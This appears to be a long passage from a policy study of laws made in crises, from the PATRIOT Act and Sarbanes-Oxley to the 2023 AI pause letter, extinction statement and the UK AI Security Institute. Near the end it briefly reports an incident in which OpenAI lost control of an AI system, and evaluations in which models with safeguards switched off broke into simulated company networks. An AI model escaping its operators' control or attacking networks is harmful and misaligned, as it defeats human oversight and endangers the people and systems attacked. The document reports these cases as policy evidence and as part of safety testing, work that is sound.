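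One provision that stayed temporary, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records. Two months after the 2006 renewal, a secret court began approving orders under it for the telephone records of millions of Americans. Congress extended section 215 several more times before the public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked one of the orders. The next expiry date, in June 2015, gave reformers leverage because the agencies needed a vote to keep the power, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry dates reliably made Congress revisit section 215, but most legislators could not judge how officials were using it until Snowden illegally disclosed the order.

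The remaining temporary provisions lapsed in March 2020. Both houses passed bills to renew them that spring but never agreed on a single text, so the powers ended even though neither house had voted to end them.

### The Solarium Commission and cyber incident reporting

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to propose a national strategy for cyberspace, and put several of its own members on it. In March 2020 the commission published more than 80 recommendations, including a national law requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents to the government. Nine months later, investigators found that Russian intelligence had broken into US agencies and companies through software made by SolarWinds.

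The law on reporting cyber incidents was the slowest of the three cases and the closest to the patient "softening up" that Kingdon described. Legislators disagreed about which companies should report and whether they should have 24 or 72 hours to do so. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supply line, which added to the pressure for a law. Sponsors still failed to get the reporting rule into that year's defence bill. It passed in March 2022 as part of a spending package, with a limit of 72 hours for serious incidents and 24 hours for ransom payments.

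Even then, the new law did not require companies to report anything, because Congress had left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which companies and incidents it covered. CISA's 2024 draft rule would have applied to about 316,000 entities, and industry groups objected that this was far more than Congress had intended. The agency then missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule, so nearly five years after SolarWinds became public, the duty to report had not taken effect. Having a recommendation ready had helped to get the statute passed, but CISA still had to make the hardest choices long after the crisis was over.

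gabsherm adds that the government implemented roughly 80 percent of the commission's recommendations within five years. The commission's successor project reached that figure in 2024 by counting recommendations that were nearing implementation. Only about half were complete.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the studies Congress did not use

Accounting fraud at Enron, an energy company, began to come to light in October 2001. The House passed a fairly mild bill the following April, but the Senate did not debate the subject on the floor until July. By then the telecommunications company WorldCom had admitted to an even larger fraud, the stock market was on its way to losing more than a third of its value in a year, and elections were four months away. The Senate debated for one week, with limits on amendments, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002. Mercer Bullard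 (2012), defending the Act before Congress ten years later, pointed out that only three of 525 votes were cast against it, and that many of its provisions reflected policies people had debated for years.

The Yale law professor Roberta Romano, the act's leading critic, saw that long history as part of the problem. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she used Kingdon's theory to explain how old proposals became law by being attached to a new scandal. Her main example is the rule that stops accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under President Clinton, had spent years trying to impose a full ban, but accountants had support in both parties, and in November 2000 he had to settle for a partial ban. Less than two years later, the accountants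 had lost their influence, and Senate Democrats turned to Levitt for advice.

Romano examined four requirements in the Act: the consulting ban, fully independent audit committees, a ban on company loans to executives, and personal certification of accounts by a company's top officers. She compared each with research in accounting and finance.

An audit committee is the group of directors who oversee a company's auditors. Of 16 studies on whether making every member independent improved a company's performance or its accounts, ten found no benefit and one gave inconsistent results. The other five found a benefit, but Romano considered three of them unreliable because their methods were flawed. A few studies found that having a financial expert on the committee helped. Congress required every member to be independent, but required companies only to disclose whether they had an expert.

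The case against the consulting ban rested on 25 studies. Most compared the fees companies paid their auditors for other services with signs of poor auditing, such as accounts the company later had to correct. Fifteen found no connection, one found none among the largest accounting firms, and three found that consulting went with better audits. Six found some harm, including a prominent study that one of Levitt's former colleagues had submitted to the Senate committee. Its result disappeared when other researchers refined the model. A review panel set up at Levitt's request had also examined 37 audits by firms that did other work for the client. It found none that the extra work had damaged, and judged that it had helped in about a quarter of them.

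The evidence is substantial, but Romano acknowledged that much of it was not yet available in July 2002. According to her references, 13 of the 25 consulting studies and seven of the 16 audit-committee studies appeared in 2003 or later, though some had circulated earlier as drafts. She argued that legislators had still seen enough to hesitate, and that they did not follow up when three witnesses mentioned contrary findings. The studies also tested for a general relationship across many companies, so they could easily miss an effect confined to a few enormous frauds, the kind of scandal the law addressed. Romano assessed only four of the Act's requirements and did not cover, for example, the new public board that supervises auditors.

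The loan ban does not fit Romano's account of ready-made ideas, because nobody had been campaigning for one. The Senate committee's bill would have required companies to disclose loans to executives. Late in the process, two senators replaced this with a ban, and the Senate accepted it without debate. Romano called the ban "self-evidently a public policy error", because companies often made such loans to help executives buy shares, which gives them a stake in the company's success. Her evidence on this point was one later study, in which an executive who bought 100 shares with a loan ended up owning only about eight more.

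The costs were higher for small companies relative to their revenue. In a survey of finance officers, companies with annual revenue above $5 billion expected to spend about $2.9 million on outside help to meet the rules on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. Companies with revenue below $25 million expected to spend about $222,000, roughly 15 times as much relative to those revenue limits. Only ten small companies answered, so the ratio is a rough guide at best.

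### Coffee's case for acting while voters are angry

John Coffee of Columbia Law School argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that investors can prevail over the financial industry only after a crisis. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. Millions of investors each have a little to gain from a financial rule, so few of them organise to get it. Banks and accounting firms are few and have a great deal at stake, so they hire lobbyists. A crisis temporarily reverses the advantage, because voters are angry and a politician can make a reputation by leading them. Once attention fades, the industry gradually weakens the law through soft rules, light enforcement and partial repeal. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

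Levitt's campaign supports both scholars. To Romano, the proposal failed in 2000 but succeeded in 2002 because a scandal let a weak idea escape scrutiny. Under Coffee's theory, it failed in 2000 because accountants lobbied against it, so waiting for a calmer debate would have meant having no ban. Which reading is right depends on whether the ban was worth having. The theory of collective action cannot settle that, because an organised industry may be right that a rule it opposes is bad.

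Coffee's best evidence comes from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform after the financial crisis. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), Coffee wrote that regulators had never adopted the planned limits on bankers' incentive pay and had relaxed the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Coffee thought the first figure was probably too low and the second might be too high. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. In a review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and its own supervisors, and found that the looser approach adopted after the 2018 law had also made supervision less effective.

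One of Coffee's observations does not favour speed. After 2008, Europe reformed its financial rules more slowly than the United States and then reversed far less of its reform. No single party can take control across the European Union, so neither reformers nor lobbyists can win everything at once. He also thought Europe had arguably done less in the first place, which left less to undo.

Coffee holds that flaws in reform laws usually disappear quickly. Romano disagrees in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), noting that Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from Sarbanes-Oxley's rule that an outside auditor must vouch for their internal controls, 11 years to make fairly small changes to a 1977 law on foreign bribery, and decades to repeal the separation of commercial and investment banking. The history of the auditor rule reconciles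 much of their disagreement. The SEC kept postponing the rule for the smallest companies until Congress exempted them in 2010, so they never had to comply, and regulators relaxed the auditing standard for others within a few years. Flaws were fixed fairly fast where an agency had the power to fix them, but companies had to wait for Congress when the flaw was in the statute itself, as with the loan ban.

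### What a sunset clause changes

Romano expects legislators to act during a crisis because voters would punish them for doing nothing. She wants crisis laws to carry a sunset clause, so that Congress reconsiders them when more is known. In her 2005 proposal, a regulator would review the law after three or four years, and Congress could require it to collect and weigh the academic research. She recognised that a regulator will seldom recommend ending its own powers, so she suggested an outside panel of academics, industry representatives and investors. By 2014 she also wanted regulators to be able to waive rules and test alternatives on a small scale. In *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, Romano and Levin (2021) argue that sunset clauses are needed because crisis laws are hard to change, while financial markets keep innovating.

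Sunset clauses matter so much in the United States because most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to proceed. Opponents of an ordinary law need those 60 votes to change it, as Romano noted of Sarbanes-Oxley. A sunset clause shifts that burden to supporters, who need 60 votes to renew the law, so 41 senators can end it even if a majority still favours it.

On Coffee's theory, the renewal vote helps the industry because it comes when the public has stopped paying attention. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) reports Romano's answers that financial firms often want different things, that investors have organised groups such as pension funds and unions on their side, and that a formal review would make any industry influence visible. These answers are reasonable for rules against fraud, where pension funds have a clear interest, but weaker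 for rules that protect the whole financial system. Coffee points out that investors' usual representatives may side with the banks on those rules, since stricter ones can mean less lending and fewer jobs.

The PATRIOT Act is imperfect evidence for Romano's proposal because the intelligence agencies, a powerful organised interest, wanted to keep their powers. The expiry date forced them to ask Congress for a renewal, whereas a bank that dislikes a rule would only have to block its renewal. Legislators could instead require a review but leave the rule in force unless they vote to change it. That would protect the rule from a lapse like the one in 2020, but it would also let Congress ignore the review.

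### Whether hurried laws fare worse

Romano's own comparison of important US banking laws passed during crises with those passed in calmer times comes closest to measuring legislative haste. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* finds that the crisis laws followed much heavier media coverage, went through less open deliberation and had a larger regulatory effect. It does not show that the crisis laws were worse, because scholars have no accepted measure of a statute's quality. Romano instead infers poorer decisions from poorer procedure. The crisis laws also came from Congresses with more liberal members, who might have regulated more heavily even if they had acted more slowly.

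The US securities laws of the 1930s, one of Romano's historical cases, followed years of Senate hearings, yet she still believes that their benefits have not justified their costs. If she is right, long deliberation did not produce good law. She objects partly to federal regulation itself, not only to haste, and would leave most regulation of companies to the states.

Counting later amendments and repeals would not settle the matter either, because legislators amend laws for different reasons. Relief for small companies under Sarbanes-Oxley corrected what even Coffee regards as an excess. He attributes the cuts to Dodd-Frank mostly to lobbyists. Fehsenfeld's example of a third reason is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which legislators passed almost unanimously despite flaws they admitted. Both parties joined in amending it several times over the next 50 years. He concludes that when both parties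 are willing, Congress should pass the law first and fix it later.

Fehsenfeld contrasts the Clean Air Act with Dodd-Frank, which won the votes of only three Republican senators and was weakened when Republicans took power. Sarbanes-Oxley also fits his pattern. It passed within weeks of WorldCom's disclosure with almost no opposition, and its main requirements have survived. Dodd-Frank passed 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed, and much of it eroded within a decade. In these few cases, support from both parties is a better guide to how long a law lasted than how quickly it passed.

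However, a law's survival is not evidence of its quality. The consulting ban has lasted even though most of the research Romano collected found no problem for it to solve. Levitt had the proposal ready long before Enron, and years of advocacy had made it familiar to the people who wrote the bill but did not show that it would improve audits. The loan ban, which two senators improvised, suggests that having nothing prepared can be worse. But a prepared proposal can still be unsound, and the time to check is before a crisis, because by July 2002 hardly anyone in Congress was asking whether the proposals were sound.

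## The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

When ChatGPT made AI a political subject, the people most worried about catastrophe had no proposal as well developed as Levitt's consulting ban. Their two best-known campaigns of 2023 were short public statements with many signatures. On 29 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction.

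### Drafting and policy detail

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March. It proposed that labs and outside experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs would not pause. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, audits and liability for harm caused by AI.

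Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first saw the letter when asked to sign it. The institute did not say how long drafting took, but the letter cites OpenAI's technical report, published with GPT-4, so the staff must have settled the final text within about two weeks of that release.

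The letter's signatures were collected in haste. Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, when nobody was yet checking signatures, and people added false names, including that of Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta. Commenters on the forum post *FLI open letter* pointed out that LeCun had heard about the false signature, so removing it could not undo all the damage. The institute tightened its checks within days.

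A larger gap was that the institute had not defined "more powerful than GPT-4", the threshold for the pause. It suggested measuring the computation used in a training run but proposed no figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed the amount used for GPT-4. The institute also conceded that the measures it wanted from governments would take longer than six months, but it hoped the letter would "channel the political will" for them. Max Tegmark, the co-founder who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies.

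The Future of Life Institute gave more detail in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), published on 12 April, two weeks after the letter's release. Its seven recommendations included compulsory outside audits and strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems, who would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Governments would also require a risk assessment before granting access to large amounts of computing power, and chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. The institute could produce the paper quickly because specialists had already done much of the work. It took its design for a national AI agency from a 2021 proposal by the economist Anton Korinek, and its audit scheme from the EU's draft AI Act. But the paper's section on computing power set no threshold, and a legislator who wanted to adopt the recommendations would have had to draft the legislation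 from scratch.

The extinction statement began with David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher. In a magazine comment that April, *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), he had asked why so few experts were speaking up about the danger. The Center for AI Safety first showed the one-sentence statement to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. The statement then reached the major AI companies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", comparable to pandemics and nuclear war.

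The sentence deliberately contained no policy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message". The center's one-page *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* endorsed three proposals from others: legal liability, closer scrutiny of how developers build general-purpose models, and human oversight of automated systems. The center promised to issue its own recommendations soon.

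Some advocates wrote detailed policies based on the extinction risk, but only in time for the Bletchley Park summit that November. In *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper prepared for the summit, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI proposed a single international project for the most advanced AI and a cap of 10^24 operations per training run for everyone else. Outside researchers have estimated that OpenAI used about 20 times as much for GPT-4, so the cap would have ruled out training a model that was already on sale. In March the Future of Life Institute had wanted to stop only models beyond GPT-4. People who shared its fears still disagreed widely seven months later about where to set the limit.

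### Who signed

More than 1,000 people had signed the pause letter when the press first reported it, and more than 30,000 had by September. They included Bengio, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier in March. Few signatories worked at the leading AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

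Altman did sign the extinction statement, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. The center had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Musk did not sign this time, and neither did Meta's leaders.

The company heads could sign the statement because it committed them to nothing. In Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), David Meyer argued that the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting their future options. Stix and Maas had wanted people with different concerns to back the same measure, whereas the signatories of May 2023 shared a concern but did not agree on any measure.

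### What changed, and what ChatGPT would have changed anyway

The clearest change was in how officials talked. On 30 March a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wanted. She pointed to principles the administration had published the previous October, before ChatGPT was released. When the reporter quoted a researcher's warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", the room laughed and she thanked him for the drama, as the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records. Within days of the extinction statement, John Kirby of the National Security Council said the government took the risk "extremely seriously", according to Fox News (2023).

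In those nine weeks, however, Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of the leading companies on 4 May, and Altman had testified to the Senate. Jean-Pierre told reporters that President Biden had been "extensively briefed on ChatGPT" (PBS, *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress*). MeriTalk reported that Jen Easterly, director of the US cybersecurity agency, had compared AI with nuclear weapons the month before the statement.

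On 24 May 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists "existential threats" among the risks discussed. The Center for AI Safety did not publish its statement until six days later, so the idea had already reached Downing Street, possibly through the same company heads.

Politicians did use the statement. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited it when she called for a global expert panel on AI (ANSA, 2023). In the same speech she said there was a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide the technology (Newsio, 2023). In October, Sunak (2023) quoted the statement in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* and said it mattered because leaders have a responsibility to act when the biggest developers warn of such risks.

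But Sunak also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He announced a government institute to study the risks. The extinction statement proposed no policy, so it could support that response as easily as a licensing law. Its organisers had therefore gained attention but not much influence over what governments did in response.

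In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said that its letter had started the global conversation about AI risk. It listed a stricter draft of the EU's AI Act, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing public alarm among the events that followed. These also came after the release of ChatGPT, so the letter may not have caused them. In December 2022, months before the letter, EU governments had already agreed a position that covered general-purpose AI. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, is a better example of the letter's influence. By the institute's account, UNESCO used the letter to urge governments to put its existing ethics principles into practice faster.

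Polls also cannot separate the campaigns' effect from that of people's first use of chatbots. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. The first survey came about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the rise spans both campaigns and the months when people first used chatbots. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll conducted before the center published its statement. In that poll, 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.

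The effect on experts is easier to attribute to the statement. Krueger later told Canadian members of parliament that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such worries only in private. Both men helped organise the statement, so they have reason to think it important. Still, ChatGPT alone would not have led the heads of three rival companies to publicly endorse the same statement, and Sunak cited their endorsement.

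### Allies, labels and money

The institute's quarrel with researchers who study AI's present harms began within two days of the pause letter. The letter's first footnote cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. On 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts whose work the letter cited had objected to it. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors published a reply the same day, arguing that talk of future minds distracted from exploited workers and biased systems. When the extinction statement appeared, Bender wrote that people should worry about what corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

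The two sides disagreed much less about policy. The Future of Life Institute's April brief opened with misinformation and discrimination, and the Center for AI Safety took two of its three borrowed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a prominent critic of the technology industry. Both sides wanted audits and legal liability. They competed for attention and to have officials adopt their description of the problem, as Stix and Maas had feared. Publishing a joint list of measures first might have prevented some of this competition, but the list would have taken time to negotiate, and some company heads might not have signed the center's statement as a result.

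The campaigns also helped to spread the label "doomer". Hendrycks was already complaining in May 2023 of a belief that only "a handful of doomers" feared catastrophe. He hoped that famous signatories would correct it, but the statement also gave reporters extinction as a headline. The organisers could not control which other views people attached to theirs. The researcher quoted in the White House briefing room, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little, yet the reporter went straight from the letter to his prediction. Leicht later thought that the insult "decel", for someone who wants to slow technology down, would stick to safety advocates in Europe and hurt them there.

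Critics also suspected that AI companies were warning of extinction to get rules that suited them. They could point to Altman, who had asked the Senate to license powerful models. A week later, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* recalled, he suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's rules, a threat he soon withdrew. In June, *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 for lighter treatment under the AI Act. The suspicion fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter, since a pause would have hurt OpenAI more than almost anyone. It also does not show that the warnings were false, and Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement though they had no AI company's products to protect.

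Reporters then looked at who funded the organizations behind the two texts. Reuters described Musk's foundation as a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, after first calling it the primary one. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy had also given the Center for AI Safety more than $5 million. The fellowships predated both texts, so this story would probably have come out anyway. But it appeared after the same donors' grantees had become famous that spring, and it supported critics who described concern about extinction as the project of a few rich men.

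### Warnings about AI-assisted pathogens

People who wanted to make the danger of extinction concrete often talked about biological weapons. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. Miotti cited this forecast as a reason to act at once. By the end of 2024 Leicht thought such warnings had sounded too urgent and damaged advocates' credibility.

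The studies of that period mostly support Leicht's view of the evidence. In January 2024 RAND, a research organisation, published the results of an exercise in which teams planned biological attacks. Teams with a language model did not produce significantly more workable plans than teams with only the internet. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people the same month and found at most a slight benefit.

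Developers' reports began to change in May 2025, five months after Leicht wrote. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. On a test of practical virology problems published that spring, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, which is not a disinterested party, had helped write the test. Bengio and colleagues confirmed in their 2026 report that several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would give novices serious help.

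Laboratory evidence has been less alarming. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices tasks like those needed to produce a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but again by margins too small to be conclusive. The trial, published in February 2026, used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

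Amodei's forecast therefore looks much better than it did when Leicht was writing. By the time its two to three years began to run out, his company and its main rival were treating the danger as a real possibility, although nobody had shown that a novice with a chatbot could make a weapon. Officials who dismissed the warnings in 2024 did so shortly before the evidence changed.

Leicht's claim about credibility is harder to check, because he named no official who had stopped listening. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is evidence against a lasting loss of credibility. Although the plan rejected much of the previous administration's approach to AI, it warned that AI could help malicious people make dangerous pathogens and called for stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. Individual advocates may have lost some trust because of their earlier warnings,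 but the subject stayed on the policy agenda.

### The pause and extinction framings since 2023

The demand for a pause continued, but its supporters changed the terms. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that development can be safe and the public strongly supports it. These conditions fixed a weakness of the 2023 letter, whose six-month pause had no connection to how long the safety work would take, but the statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed. More than 134,000 people have signed it, about four times as many as signed the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signatories as the broadest group yet to sign an open letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates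 and public figures from both left and right.

By autumn 2026 OpenAI itself spoke of slowing or stopping development, while President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. People were still making the arguments of 2023, but there was no consensus behind them. This is weak evidence of the two texts' influence, because events had given people new reasons to make the same arguments. In August 2026 the Future of Life Institute's newsletter reported that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for the option of a slowdown. The same issue covered an incident in which OpenAI had lost control of an AI system.

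Krueger told the Canadian members of parliament that the world was still not taking the steps needed to reduce the risk of extinction. In his view, the companies' growing power since ChatGPT had made them harder to regulate. He now suggested that governments could stop the race by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, a far more drastic step than any the signatories had endorsed in 2023.

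## The UK's AI Safety Institute

In 2023 the British government set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI models, but passed no law about them. The institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, is the clearest candidate from that year for a case in which acting early worked. Ministers committed the money before deciding exactly how to spend it, and staff began work before anyone had reliable tests.

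### From a taskforce to a permanent institute

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes Britain's "pro-innovation" strategy before ChatGPT, in which existing regulators supervised how people used AI with a light touch and nobody regulated the technology itself. The government restated this strategy in a White Paper on 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter appeared. Viscount Camrose, a technology minister, later accepted that the White Paper's tone had stressed innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety", according to a UK Parliament committee transcript.

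On 24 April ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They copied the idea from the taskforce that had obtained Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. At first they wanted it to build British AI capability and encourage adoption as well as work on safety. In June Rishi Sunak's government appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in the *Financial Times* that April for slowing the race to "God-like AI". Under him the taskforce concentrated on the dangers of frontier models.

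Sunak had also called an international summit for the autumn, which gave the taskforce a deadline. At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, governments issued a declaration on frontier risks, and a smaller group of governments and leading developers agreed that governments would help test new models before and after release. The testing agreement had no legal force. Sunak also used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute as the taskforce's permanent successor, a little over six months after ministers had announced the money. The OECD (2026) calls it the world's first government-backed AI safety body, and lists the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore among the countries that set up equivalents.

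### Starting without methods, powers or guaranteed access

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, acknowledged how little the government knew. In her foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, she quoted Alan Turing: "we can only see a short distance ahead". Researchers had no accepted way to measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon or would evade its operators' control. The institute had no legal right to access models, and companies had not agreed how early they would provide them. No one had decided what should happen if a model did badly.

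The institute could start anyway because its design did not depend on the answers. It was a research organisation inside a government department, so its staff could replace a poor test without asking Parliament to change the law. Companies took part voluntarily and had no rule to comply with, so an early mistake by the institute would do them little harm. The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

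Hiring mattered more than any of this. Hogarth wrote that the technology department had one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. The institute then recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, which helped build trust with the companies, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* by the American think tank CEPA. By October 2026 the institute had more than a hundred technical experts, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

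The institute gained access to models more slowly than it hired staff. In May 2024 the House of Commons committee on science and technology reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was supposed to be a focus of its work. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes this as a breach of what the companies had agreed at Bletchley. In a statement on WiredGov, the committee said it wanted the next government to name the developers responsible and to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if existing regulators lacked the necessary powers. Later that year the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. By 2026, CEPA reported, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all agreed to share models before deployment. These agreements cover most of the strongest American models but not the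 open-weight Chinese ones, which anyone can download and run.

### What the institute has found

The institute made some of its methods public in 2024 by releasing Inspect, free software for testing AI models, which outside researchers can use and extend. The AI Security Institute says its research grants total more than £15 million.

The institute's tests of hacking ability show the benefit of having started early. Its researchers build simulated company networks and test how far a model can break into them unaided. In April 2026 a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they took five hours. The conditions favoured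 the models because the researchers had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the government had its own evidence of how quickly the danger had grown in eight months. A body founded in 2026 would have struggled to produce that evidence, because it takes years to build the networks and assemble the staff to run them.

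In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the institute's researchers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. OpenAI had its own reasons to want these weaknesses found, so the example shows what an institute can achieve through voluntary testing when its interests and a company's coincide.

The third result was political. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that companies were using AI to build their next models. They said capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, though they described this as highly uncertain. They also said current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human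 control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. He called for international agreement on human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI a force for good.

Burnham had other influences besides the letter. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he had spoken that weekend to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently carried out with the help of AI tools, had also just given him a focusing event at home. But in an exchange that the Labour MP Liam Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he told the MPs that his intervention had come partly from the institute, and he credited Sunak with founding it.

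### Three prime ministers and a new name

A Labour prime minister's praise for an institute created by a Conservative is good evidence that it avoided becoming a party cause. Labour kept the institute after winning the general election of July 2024. Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026 and scattered responsibility for technology policy across government, as Ball (2026) described in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, but the institute survived. The autumn Budget then put £500 million into a package that included testing frontier AI, though the money also had to pay for cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

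Between these two events, on 14 February 2025, Starmer's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change of name at the Munich Security Conference, along with a new team to study criminal misuse. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* treated the new name as a change of direction, which the government denied. In a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), it said that the name better described what the team had always worked on, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that the team's work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers were narrowing the institute's public image when a new American administration was hostile to talk of AI safety. The hacking tests and the letter of 2026 suggest that the institute kept studying catastrophic risks.

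### The law that ministers promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government's first legislative programme, announced that July, repeated the aim but contained no AI bill. Ministers then began drafting one. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, which relied on press reports, the bill would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turned the AI Safety Institute into a separate body at arm's length from ministers.

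Ministers never introduced the bill. They postponed it in 2025, reportedly to align with the Trump administration, and then discussed a broader bill that would also address a dispute over AI and copyright. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords was still calling for a law. The member quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which had called the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

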